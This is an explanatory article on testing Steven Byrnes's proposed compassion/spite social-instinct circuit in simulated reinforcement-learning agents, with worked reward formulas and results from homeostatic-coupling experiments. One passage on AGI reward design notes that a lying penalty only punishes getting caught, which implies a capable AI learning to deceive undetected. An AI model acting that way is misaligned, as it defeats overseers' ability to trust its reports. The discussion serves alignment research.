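# Testing proposed human social instincts in simulated learning agents

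## What is being tested, and why in simulation

Human social instincts are the inborn reactions behind compassion, guilt, envy, the wish for approval and much else in social life. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants to work out how these reactions arise in the brain and build an edited version of them into a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Such a machine might care about people for some of the reasons that people care about each other. The design needs testing before anyone relies on it. Researchers could write the instincts as a program, put it into simple learning agents, raise those agents among others in a simulated world, and compare their development with that of children. Nobody has yet run the whole test, though several fields have done work close to parts of it.

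### Reinforcement learning

The agents in such a test learn by reinforcement learning, which trains a program through trial, error and reward. The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it senses and acts on is its *environment*. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) explains the method with a simulated creature, the spark, which swims near a patch of light. Two of its neurons serve as eyes and two move its flippers. Its wiring is set by three numbers, which determine how strongly each eye affects the flipper on its own side, how strongly it affects the opposite flipper, and how fast the spark swims in the dark. Before every try, the program nudges these numbers at random. If the try goes better than earlier ones, it counts as a reward and the wiring shifts in the direction of the nudge, while a worse try counts as a punishment.

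The *reward function* is the rule that scores what happens. For a creature meant to find the light, it can simply give one point for each unit of light that reaches the creature's eyes. The *policy* is how the agent turns what it senses into what it does. In the spark, the policy is the three numbers.

An agent with a harder task also needs a way to tell that a dark spot two strokes from the light is better than one by the far wall, although neither earns any reward at the moment. A *value function* provides this by giving a learned estimate of future reward. The value V(s) of a situation s is the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one future step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant reward count for less.

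An *actor-critic* learner keeps the policy and the value function as separate parts, the actor and the critic, and trains both on the critic's mistakes. After each move it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the new situation. Say the critic values the spark's starting point at 4. One stroke earns 1 unit of light and ends at a point that the critic values at 5, and γ is 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5. The stroke turned out better than the critic had predicted, so the actor becomes likelier to repeat it from there, and the critic raises its figure for the starting point. A *model-based* learner also builds a model of how the environment responds. A spark of this kind could run a left turn and a right turn through its model, and pick whichever leads to the higher value, before it moved a flipper.

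Experience changes an agent's policy, value function and model, but the reward function stays as the programmer wrote it. Small changes to the reward function have large effects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it gets better and better at Reversi. If the two signs are swapped, it gets better and better at losing, which is in effect a different game.

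### Byrnes's picture of the brain

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts that Byrnes still revises, applies this scheme to people. He says the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that no programmer has yet reproduced. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk by another writer who had been working on similar ideas since 2016, calls the result a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature.

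Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. It starts life producing useless output, such as twitches, and acquires its skills and concepts within one lifetime. Genes set the wiring of the Steering Subsystem, which is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some of this wiring runs reflexes. Mice, for example, apparently have a circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead and connects directly to another for running away. The Steering Subsystem also supplies the learner's reward function, in which pain is bad and food is good when one is hungry. The inborn components of that function are innate drives. A squirrel and a human may have similar learning machinery but want different things because their Steering Subsystems reward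 different things. A wish to get out of debt is a learned goal that traces back to innate drives.

Byrnes describes a particular difficulty with social drives in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. The sting depends on neurons that came to represent the acquaintance, the politics and the implication during your lifetime, and the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons those will be. Anyone who proposes a social circuit therefore has to explain how hardwired machinery detects what a learned model of the world contains.

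Much of this picture is disputed. Byrnes acknowledges in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, since they hold that evolution equipped it with specialised modules. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, though Byrnes thinks much of that disagreement depends on how broadly the term is defined.

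Byrnes's arguments for placing social motives in the Steering Subsystem vary in strength. One is that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. This shows that a learner needs some reward, but it leaves open whether kindness needs its own reward or could be a habit learned because it helps relieve hunger and avoid pain. Evidence from rodents is more relevant, because researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression and others that orchestrate parenting. For humans, Byrnes relies on everyday observation. He would be more pleased to hear that a film star secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him far more. He takes this as a sign that the wish for admiration is innate.

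### Copying the social instincts

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, the last post of the series, Byrnes separates the question of how the brain's reinforcement learning works from the question of what exactly its reward function is. A neuroscientist can study the first without a full answer to the second, because an experiment needs little more than the knowledge that rats like cheese and dislike electric shocks. Byrnes has the impression that thousands of papers deal with the first question and almost none deal directly with the second. He wants to answer the social part of the second by finding the innate reactions, stating each as a fairly simple function from inputs to outputs, and explaining how a lifetime of learning turns them into social and moral behaviour. His own candidates include a "compassion / spite circuit".

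The motive is practical, because whoever builds a brain-like AGI will have to write its reward function. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) expects developers to begin as they do today, by trying obvious rewards and fixing whatever goes wrong. He thinks this approach will fail dangerously once the system is capable enough. For example, a penalty for lying can take effect only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice it penalizes getting caught.

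Humans show that some reward function leads to compassion and respect for norms, some of the time. Intelligence alone does not seem to produce them. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who reason and plan well but have very different social drives, and he concludes that an AGI will lack typical human social drives unless its makers build them in. He would leave out other human instincts, such as rage and the lust for power, if their circuits can be separated from the rest.

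This matters most if AGI is brain-like, but the strongest systems of December 2026 are built on language models. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, a newsletter from mid-November, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one combined index of ability and slightly behind on another. Byrnes thinks language models get most of their abilities by learning to imitate text. At the end of 2025 he guessed that they would plateau before reaching AGI, though he granted that they had not plateaued yet. They still have not, and Zvi describes capabilities as advancing "scary fast". In his next annual review, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still holds that the brain's learning algorithm is different from that of language models and more powerful.

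He has some company among the researchers described in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, who favour world models or pure reinforcement learning. By contrast, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* questions how much of a new paradigm AGI would need, and argues that AGI will very likely share neural networks, and probably deep learning, with the chatbots. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, so the boundary between language models and reinforcement-learning agents is less sharp than it was. Tests of social drives in reinforcement-learning agents are preparation for one possible future, and bear indirectly on today's leading models.

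### Why a circuit on paper is not enough

Nobody can tell from a plausible circuit alone how its owner will behave, because behaviour comes from the drive, the learning and the upbringing together. Goslings, for example, fix on a conspicuous object between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follow it. The object is normally their mother, but in her absence it can be another animal, a boot or a box.

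Byrnes sketches a circuit that would produce this. During those few hours, a crude inborn detector of mother-like objects trains a learned recogniser. The training then stops permanently, and the gosling gets reward for staying close to whatever the recogniser identifies. The same circuit can therefore lead a gosling to follow its mother or a box, depending on what it saw during training.

His sketch of the fear of strangers has more steps. An inborn rule makes a small child afraid when an adult is near, unless the child's learned predictions indicate safety. At the first meeting, the child has no predictions about this adult, so it becomes afraid. At the second, it expects to be afraid, and is. If the stranger then stays for a while, plays and does no harm, the fear wears off, the predictions change, and the child is relaxed at the third meeting. The same rule can therefore lead to fear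 or ease, depending on how the stranger behaves. Byrnes offers both sketches as practice in this kind of reasoning and does not claim that either is biologically accurate.

Upbringing alone is not enough either. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly in human homes from birth, and Byrnes notes that the stories often end in severe injuries.

When several drives act together for years, among other agents that are also learning, nobody can work out the consequences by thought alone, but a computer can simulate them. Simulation also allows experiments that no one could perform on a child. A researcher can rear the same individual in two different homes, delete one drive, or repeat a whole childhood from a hundred random starting points to see how much chance alone changes the result. Byrnes's plan for 2026 included writing pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and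 working out which parts of a design researchers could test in advance.

### Three questions

A simulated upbringing might help to answer three questions, and they are easy to run together.

A simulation tests whether a proposed design runs and whether it produces the behaviour its author claims, such as a drive that leads agents to help an injured companion. Writing the program is useful in itself, because it can expose gaps that a prose theory hides. If the agents do help, the drive is sufficient for that behaviour in that world, with that learning algorithm. A failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the learning algorithm rather than the drive.

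Showing that a proposed instinct is sufficient to produce a behaviour does not show that humans work that way. Bhatia and Banerjee wired their first sparks by hand to steer towards light, then set out to have a spark learn the same behaviour. Someone who watched only the swimming could not tell whether a spark had been wired to do it or had learned it. An agent might likewise comfort others because of an innate drive, or because it has learned that companions who feel better share their food. Confirming that humans have the instinct therefore takes evidence from brains as well as behaviour. Byrnes asks for data on neural wiring to support what he calls his "armchair hypothesizing", and he lists a careful check of his neuroscience among the field's open problems. He writes that if the neuroscience is wrong, the rest of the series should be thrown out too.

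Even a faithful copy of human instincts might not make an AGI safe. Byrnes's biggest concern about the plan is that these instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society with some balance of power, and that these conditions may have to hold for as long as the agent runs. He doubts that anyone could arrange this for an AGI. It is also not obvious that safety requires a human-like mind. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. A design could therefore be useful engineering even if it is wrong about people, and the edited instincts Byrnes has in mind would deliberately differ from human ones.

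A yes to the first question therefore doesn't imply a yes to the second, and a yes to both wouldn't settle the third. Byrnes himself doubts that tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, could establish safety on their own.

The test would go roughly in this order. Programmers write the proposed circuit as code and try it in small worlds, as the aintelope project set out to do, while researchers use simulated evolution to search for other candidates. Researchers then choose the human data for comparison and build a world in which social development can happen, drawing on existing models of infant social skills. They raise animals and agents under matched conditions, disable parts of the circuit one at a time, and look for experiments that tell rival designs apart. Finally, they judge whether the results would carry over to a brain-like AGI, whether the experiments might harm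 the agents, and what should count as a pass.

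## Writing the proposed circuit as a program

Byrnes's most detailed proposal is the compassion/spite circuit, an inborn mechanism that would make people want their friends to feel good and their enemies to feel bad. He first published it in 2024 and revised it in May 2026 as a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He thinks an account of social instincts should ideally be readable pseudocode that fits everyday behaviour, evolution and the wiring of the brain. Because he has so far published only prose and diagrams, anyone who wants to run the circuit must write the code and settle many details.

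He has little doubt about the parts of the circuit that detect other people and predict inborn reactions, and feels "pretty good" about those that control attention and read other people's feelings. But he calls the complete circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### The symbol grounding problem

Byrnes calls the difficulty described earlier the symbol grounding problem. An inborn circuit has to react to concepts that the cortex has learned and stored as unlabelled entries. For example, you might react very differently if Jun told you that Xiu thinks you are cute than if Jun told you that Fang does, even though both messages would reach you through the same ears and involve the same kinds of data. Wiring the circuit to a particular region of cortex would therefore not be enough. A learning algorithm also cannot find the right entries on its own, because it needs some signal to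 correct its mistakes.

Artificial agents have the same problem. If an agent's world model is a neural network, the unit that responds to a companion's pain in one training run may respond to walls in the next, so a programmer can't know in advance which unit the reward function should read. The programmer can avoid this problem by having the reward function read the companion's pain directly from the simulator, which stores it as a number, though no such number exists for a real person. Models of homeostatic coupling, in which another agent's bodily need counts as part of one's own, can use this shortcut. It is reasonable in a study of how sympathy affects behaviour, but it leaves out the most original part of Byrnes's proposal.

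### The four components

The circuit starts with innate detectors. Byrnes thinks the brainstem contains crude detectors for things that mattered to our ancestors. A spider detector, for example, responds to certain blobs and movements, so it also fires at centipedes and misses an odd-looking spider that sits still. He proposes similar detectors for conspecifics, which respond to faces, voices, gait or touch. These social detectors all trigger what he now calls the *social attention reflex* (until April 2026, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag).

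His main evidence is that nearly all animals have inborn ways of treating their own kind, such as mating, fighting, parenting and huddling. Studies of babies offer some independent support. *Neonatal Transitions in Social Behavior and Their Implications for Autism*, by Shultz, Klin and Jones, describes reflex-like responses that turn newborns' attention towards their caregivers and give way to more flexible social behaviour within six months. These responses are evidence that orienting is inborn, but not that a single reflex produces it. This component is easy to write in a simulation, since a short function can check whether another agent is in sight or earshot.

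A detector cannot respond to a spider that you have only heard about, so Byrnes adds *short-term predictors*, which learn to predict inborn reactions. A predictor takes the current thought as input and predicts how strong the reaction will be. It then adjusts its later predictions using the error, which is the actual reaction minus the predicted one. After some experience with spiders, the word "spider" alone can produce a response, because the predictor's output can set off the reaction. In the same way, the social attention reflex can fire when you think about a friend who is abroad.

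What a predictor learns depends on what is in mind when the correction arrives, so the brain needs some control over attention and over the *learning rate*, the size of each correction. For interoception, the sense of one's own bodily state, Byrnes proposes a predictor that takes the cortex's learned concepts of feelings as input and learns only while the person is attending to their own body. This "interoceptive concept finder" learns which unlabelled concepts go with displeasure, for example, from which ones are active when the body registers displeasure. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out what the network represents.

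The learning rate has to drop to zero at other times, though the concept finder can still produce an output. Someone reading a novel about a furious hero may feel only mildly annoyed, and if the concept finder learned from that moment, it would start to link the concept of rage with mild annoyance.

The last component detects another person's feeling. If Zoe walks in looking stressed, the social attention reflex fires and, for a fraction of a second, reduces your attention to your own body. Your concepts of feelings no longer have to match your own state, so they settle into whatever fits the rest of your thoughts. Those thoughts are now about Zoe, so the concept of stress becomes active. The concept finder, which learned from your own stress, responds to it, and a gate that opens only during the reflex passes the signal to the Steering Subsystem as information about Zoe.

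Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*, though he admits that the name may overstate what could be just a learned association between how Zoe looks and the idea of stress. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he distinguishes it from ordinary empathy, which is often slow and deliberate. The simulation is brief and involuntary, and it need not lead to kindness, since a person who notices that a rival is happy may feel envy.

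The design also limits what social instincts can respond to. If you work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem cannot use that information, because it has inborn signals for arousal, pain and pleasure but none for saxophones. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can react directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think.

An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses an example in which Zoe is a tyrannical boss. One predictor, working from sight, learns that *you* get tense when she approaches. The concept finder ignores that pattern and responds when Zoe *herself* seems tense. The program needs both signals and must keep them separate.

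### The circuit as a formula

The last two quantities in the circuit are a friend-to-enemy setting and physiological arousal, the jolt of alertness that marks an encounter as important. A neighbour and a boss may both be friends, but most people react more strongly to the boss's mood.

Byrnes gives no equation. A simplified one, which is not his, would be:

reward = k × C × a × f × p

Here k sets the overall strength of the drive relative to other drives such as hunger and pain. C is 1 while the social attention reflex is active and 0 otherwise. The variable a is the agent's own arousal, from 0 to 1, and f is the friend-or-enemy setting, from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. The variable p is the other's apparent pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative).

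Suppose k = C = 1 and a = 0.5, and the other agent seems unhappy (p = −0.6). If it is a friend with f = 0.8, the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.24, and the sight is unpleasant. If it is an enemy with f = −0.8, the reward is +0.24, which is schadenfreude. If the enemy seems happy instead (p = +0.6), the reward is −0.24 again.

The formula is cruder than Byrnes's account. He suspects that very high arousal can feel bad by itself, as when a person is overwhelmed, and multiplication cannot produce that effect. He also expects the friend-or-enemy setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, rather than a single variable.

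### Sympathy and approval from one circuit

Byrnes argues that the circuit produces two different motives, although nothing in the formula represents what the other person is thinking about. *Sympathy Reward* comes from believing that someone you like feels good, with a matching penalty when they feel bad. *Approval Reward* comes from believing that someone who matters to you feels good about *you*.

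His explanation depends on when the circuit fires. The social attention reflex is especially active when somebody looks at you, talks to you or walks up to you. At those moments the other person is probably thinking about you, so if they seem pleased, they are often pleased with you. Learning assigns credit to whatever was in mind just before the reward. After many such moments, you come to want Zoe to be pleased with you for its own sake.

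In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) sorts the circuit's rewards into four groups:

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: you want them to like you and give you credit | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |

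The wish for approval and compassion are names for groups of situations in which a single drive produces reward. A programmer should therefore write one reward function and see whether the separate motives appear, since writing a function for each would assume the result. Byrnes predicts a stronger wish for approval if the circuit mostly fires when others are attending to the agent, and more compassion if it mostly fires at other times. He uses the same idea to explain some personality differences.

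For the learner to develop a wish for approval, its simulated companions need a visible direction of gaze, and their moods must depend partly on what the learner does. If their moods depended only on food and weather, their pleasure would carry no information about the learner.

Byrnes used to think that people want Zoe's approval to the extent that they like or admire her. He now thinks the desire depends on how important an encounter with her feels, which the formula represents as *a*. For example, his nine-year-old son worked tirelessly to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolized him.

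A single circuit is a simple explanation, but Byrnes concedes that the brain could equally well have two, three or seven circuits for the same behaviours. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's post about Approval Reward, also objected that the wish for approval can keep people enforcing a norm but cannot explain how they started, especially with a harmless norm such as a dress code. Byrnes answered that the social dynamics might first arise from non-social causes. A simulation that starts with newborn agents and no adults would test that answer, because the agents would have no existing norms to absorb.

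The −0.24 from a suffering friend is unpleasant, and helping is only one way to get rid of it. Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail, and each corresponds to a term in the formula. If you don't think about the person at all, or think of them as less than a person, C is 0. Seeing them as an enemy reverses f, seeing them as unimportant shrinks a, and persuading yourself that they are fine changes p.

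The easiest of these is to look away. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention, and that other social drives contribute. An agent with only sympathy may well learn to look away from a companion in pain, so the experimenter needs to record where it looks.

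### What the programmer must decide

In outline, one time step of the program could look like this:

```
C = 1 if a detector fires, or if the last thought predicts it would
if C = 1: form the new thought from sight and sound only
if C = 0: form the new thought from sight, sound and own body
p = concept_finder(feelings in the new thought)
if C = 0: correct concept_finder towards own actual pleasure
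reward = bodily_reward + k × C × a × f × p
```

In this short version, an agent that always had company would never sense its own body, and its concept finder would never learn. Byrnes avoids the problem by making the reflex last a fraction of a second. He thinks attention moves about ten times a second, but one step in a simple simulated world often represents a much longer time. The program could run the world model twice in each step, first on the agent's own state and then on the companion's. It could instead use much shorter steps, but every simulated childhood would then take more computation.

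The missing rule for f is a bigger gap. Byrnes leaves it to other social instincts but suggests one possible contribution: if good things happen while you are thinking about someone, they become more of a friend. A programmer might write this as f ← f + 0.1 × (v − f), where v measures how well things are going at that moment. Under this rule, a companion who shares food becomes a friend, while one who competes for food becomes an enemy whose pain is rewarding. Fixing f at 0.8 instead removes the spite, but the experiment then covers only half of the circuit.

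Learning rates matter for a similar reason. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* asked whether a spider landing on an exercise bike would make people afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes agreed that it would, very slightly. The bike, the basement and the lighting would each become weak evidence of danger, and later encounters with harmless bikes would weaken the link. A simulated agent with too high a learning rate would come to fear everything present when something bad happened. The world model's concepts also have to stay fairly stable once the concept finder has learned them, or the concept finder's labels will drift. Byrnes expects this stability in people after early childhood, because adults can still understand memories from decades earlier.

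The programmer must also choose which feelings the agent can have. Pleasure and displeasure are enough for the compassion/spite circuit, but Byrnes applies the same scheme to anger and pain, and he sketches a separate "drive to feel feared" that would need a signal for fear or submission. He warns that English words for emotions never match the brainstem's signals exactly. The choice also limits which feelings the agent can recognise in others, because the concept finder learns from the agent's own feelings, and an agent that cannot feel fear gives it no examples of fear to learn from.

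Earlier programs offer other ways to estimate p. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman built an agent that shares its world with others whose rewards it cannot observe. The agent generalizes from its own experience, assuming that something like physical harm is bad for everyone. EMOTE, a method by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, also uses the learner's own values as a reference to infer what another agent finds rewarding. If one agent likes green balls, it can treat another's liking for red balls as the same kind of attraction. Both programs show that an agent can use itself as a model of others, but their programmers built that step in, while in Byrnes's design it has to emerge from overlapping concepts in a learned world model.

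### Rewards for thoughts

Most reward functions in AI research are what Byrnes calls *behaviorist*, meaning they depend only on visible actions or the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that human social drives depend partly on what a person is thinking, and so amount to a rudimentary form of interpretability, the reading of a network's internal states. Curiosity rewards are one of the few established examples of non-behaviorist rewards in AI.

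Suppose an important person said something confusing an hour ago, and you only now realize it was a compliment. You feel the reward now, although nothing outside your head has changed. Byrnes explains pride similarly, saying that people picture how they would look to someone they admire and feel a weaker form of what real approval gives them. He guesses, without measurements, that some people do this 10,000 times a day.

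Reinforcement-learning software usually computes the reward in the environment, but here the reward function needs access to the agent's internal state. The reward rule stays fixed, but one of its inputs, p, comes from a component that learns.

Rewarding thoughts also seems to encourage wishful thinking. One commenter asked why people do not convince themselves that their friends are happy and enjoy the result. Byrnes replied that people do this to some extent, but that current perception and existing knowledge limit what anyone can believe. The world model learns by predicting what will happen, not by seeking pleasant beliefs, so a faithful program would have to train it only on its prediction errors. In many deep reinforcement-learning systems, reward also shapes the network that represents the world, so the agent might learn to see its companions as happy even when they are not.

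Byrnes uses another spider example to explain why the brain would reward thoughts. The genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that you only know is behind the sofa. If only the *value function* generalized from the visible spider to the hidden one, the fear would not last. When you closed your eyes, the detector would stop firing, the penalty would stop, and you would learn that spiders are harmless when your eyes are shut. Byrnes calls this kind of generalization *downstream* of the reward. In generalization *upstream* of the reward, a short-term predictor recognises that a spider is near and triggers a real penalty even when the spider is out of sight. The value function then has a reward signal to learn from, and the fear persists.

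### Would ordinary learning erase sympathy?

Some researchers think that empathy doesn't require a special circuit. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge points out that no animal can experience every possible situation, so its brain has to learn a reward model that estimates the rewards of new ones. A good world model should represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because both involve pain. The reward model may then give both a negative value, even in an animal whose innate rewards are entirely selfish. Millidge thinks evolution could later expand or restrict this basic empathy.

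Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that ordinary learning would soon correct the mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, but an adult who likes tofu does not therefore like feta, because the two taste different and the brain learns a separate value for each. "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" also have different consequences, because only the first fills my stomach. A world model that makes good predictions must distinguish them, and the reward model will learn that one is rewarding and the other is not. A baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but Byrnes thinks the feeling would not last five minutes.

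A toy calculation, which is not from either post, illustrates the argument. Suppose the value function adds up the weights of whichever features are present: "shock", "me" and "other". The agent's own shocks bring a reward of −1. If all weights start at zero, learning splits the −1 equally between "shock" and "me", giving each a weight of −0.5. The first time the agent sees a companion receive a shock, it values the sight at −0.5 because of the "shock" weight alone, which is empathy in Millidge's sense.

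Seeing its companion shocked brings the agent no penalty, however, so learning pushes the value back towards zero. At a learning rate of 0.05 for each weight, every sighting removes a tenth of the remaining value, which is about −0.06 after 20 sightings. If the agent also keeps receiving shocks itself, the weights end up at −1/3 for "shock", −2/3 for "me" and +1/3 for "other". Its own shocks are then worth −1 and its companion's are worth 0, so the negative value no longer carries over to the companion's shocks, even though the two situations still share the concept of a shock, as Byrnes says they should.

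The result depends on the agent's ability to tell itself from others. If "shock" were the only feature, and the agent and its companion received equal numbers of shocks, the agent would value both kinds at −0.5. Its sympathy would last, but only because it couldn't tell its companion's shocks from its own, and it would also underestimate its own pain. A very small neural network might confuse the two by accident.

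Byrnes's own circuit would face the same erosion if the concept finder never stopped learning. In the toy example, the finder learns a weight of −0.5 for "shock" from the agent's own experience, so it reads p = −0.5 in a companion that receives a shock. With a = 0.5 and f = 0.8, the agent gets a real reward of −0.2. The finder does not learn while it reads others, so the reading stays at −0.5 and the value function settles at −0.2. If the finder kept learning, it would correct its reading from −0.5 towards the agent's actual displeasure of −0.2. The weaker reading would shrink the reward, which would shrink the reading again, until both reached zero.

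Millidge and Byrnes may disagree less than their titles suggest. A commenter in the thread *I expected quite different argument for empathy* quotes Millidge's suggestion that another brain region could check whether the borrowed feeling concerns a friend or an enemy, and return a positive or negative reward. This mechanism is very similar to the compassion/spite circuit. The two still disagree about whether borrowed feelings can persist without it.

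The same commenter makes a better case for doing without it. In a very social species, and especially for the young, the welfare of others may predict one's own. For example, a healthy parent provides more food. Concern for others would then be an accurate prediction, so learning would not correct it. Byrnes answers that such concern should disappear when it no longer benefits the person. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but when he was old enough he started without a second thought. By the same logic, children should stop caring about their parents once they can support themselves. The commenter replies that kindness remains beneficial in almost every environment. Everyday examples cannot settle this because real people may have innate drives and also live among others who reward kindness, but a simulation can separate these two influences.

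### A small simulation to test it

The experiment needs a learner and a scripted companion in two rooms with a window between them. Shocks look the same in both rooms, with the floor flashing and the body shaking. In the first stage, the learner lives alone, finds food and receives occasional shocks, which it learns to dislike. In the second stage, only the companion receives shocks. The learner always sees them coming and can pull a lever to prevent one, but it loses some food when it does. The programmer fixes a at 0.5 and f at 0.8 in the circuit's versions, so that the rules for arousal and friendship cannot affect the result.

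| Version | Innate social reward | What Byrnes's argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | None | Slight concern at first, then none |
| Full circuit | Yes, and the concept finder does not learn while it reads the companion | Concern lasts |
| Circuit that never stops learning | Yes, but the concept finder learns all the time | Concern fades |
| Ordinary learner with a useful companion | None, but an unharmed companion passes food through the window | Concern lasts until the food stops |

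The amount of food an agent will give up to pull the lever measures its concern. With the numbers above, an agent with the full circuit should give up food worth 0.1 to prevent a shock but not food worth 0.3, and the limit should be about 0.2. An ordinary learner should soon refuse to give up any food. A second lever that requires the same amount of food but does nothing would show how often agents pull levers by chance or out of curiosity. Each version needs perhaps 20 training runs, since one agent might stumble on the useful lever early and another might never try it.

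Before comparing the versions, the experimenter should check that each agent's world model can distinguish its own shocks from its companion's. Otherwise, lasting concern in the ordinary learner could be due to the confusion described above. If the ordinary learner passes this check and still gives up reward to use the lever after hundreds of sightings, Byrnes's argument is wrong for that learning algorithm. The result is consistent with the argument if the ordinary learner's concern fades while the full circuit's lasts.

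Another variation lets the learner turn away from the window. If turning away carries a smaller penalty than pressing the lever, a learner driven by sympathy alone should learn to turn away, and the companion will keep receiving shocks.

Success with the full circuit would not rule out simpler designs. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they feel friendly towards it, and Byrnes accepts that they may do this without reading its feelings. Perhaps happy rats squeak in a certain way, and other rats find the sound innately rewarding. A programmer could add that version in a few lines by giving the companion a contented squeak and the learner an innate reward for hearing it. If the squeak stops whenever a shock arrives, this agent will pull the lever too.

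## First trials in small worlds

The published experiment closest to the shock-and-lever experiment uses food instead of shocks. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave simulated agents a body that needs energy and tested when one agent would feed another. The agents reliably fed a partner only under homeostatic coupling, when the partner's hunger counted as part of their own. This coupling resembles the compassion half of the compassion/spite circuit, with the other agent permanently set to "friend".

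### Reward from a body's needs

Homeostasis is the body's regulation of internal states, such as temperature, around a *set point*. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the programmer chooses the set point and a *drive function*, which is lowest at the set point and grows with distance from it. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

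Here β only sets the scale of the reward. In one of Yoshida and Man's worlds, the set point is an energy of 0, the drive is the square of the energy, β is 100 and a meal adds 0.1 to the energy. When a hungry agent at −0.5 eats, it moves to −0.4, so its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and it gets a reward of 9. The same meal gives a reward of 1 at −0.1 and −1 at 0, where the agent has already had enough.

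An agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can over time, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) explain in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. The algebra is short. Call the starting drive D₀ and the later drives D₁, D₂ and so on. With β = 1, the discounted reward along any path that ends at the set point adds up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

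The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise the total only by making the later drives smaller. This works only if γ is below 1, because at γ = 1 the second term vanishes and an agent that ate at once would score no better than one that first went hungry for a week.

### One agent with food and one without

Yoshida and Man modelled their first world on experiments in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has a constant supply of food, while the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each has an energy level that is High or Low. A High level falls to Low with probability 0.1 at each step, and a Low level stays Low until the agent eats. At every step the Possessor either eats, which makes its energy High, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy High. The episode ends early if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

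The experiment compares four versions of the Possessor:

| Condition | Does it observe the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count in its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the Possessor's total drive is its own drive plus w = 0.5 times the Partner's. Each agent's own drive is −ln 0.95 = 0.051 when its energy is High and −ln 0.05 = 2.996 when its energy is Low.

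Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, it is certain to stay High and the Partner stays Low, so the total drive one step later is 0.051 + 0.5 × 2.996 = 1.55. If it passes the food, the Partner becomes High, but the Possessor has a 0.1 chance of falling to Low. The Possessor's expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 0.346, and the expected total is 0.346 + 0.5 × 0.051 = 0.37, so passing is clearly better.

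Passing would still win if the weight, w, were much smaller. The gap between the High and Low drives is 2.944. Passing raises the Possessor's own expected drive by a tenth of that gap and lowers the Partner's by the whole gap, so it wins one step ahead whenever w × 2.944 is more than 0.1 × 2.944. The gap cancels out, leaving a threshold for w of 0.1, which is the chance of going hungry. In the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, w is 0, so eating wins whatever the Possessor can see.

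Yoshida and Man trained 20 Possessors in each condition with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, the agents rarely passed food and the episodes stayed short. An unfed Partner goes Low after ten steps on average, and the episode ends about ten steps later. In the "affective" and "full" conditions, the agents kept themselves and their Partners fed, and episodes lasted far longer, up to the limit of 2,000 steps.

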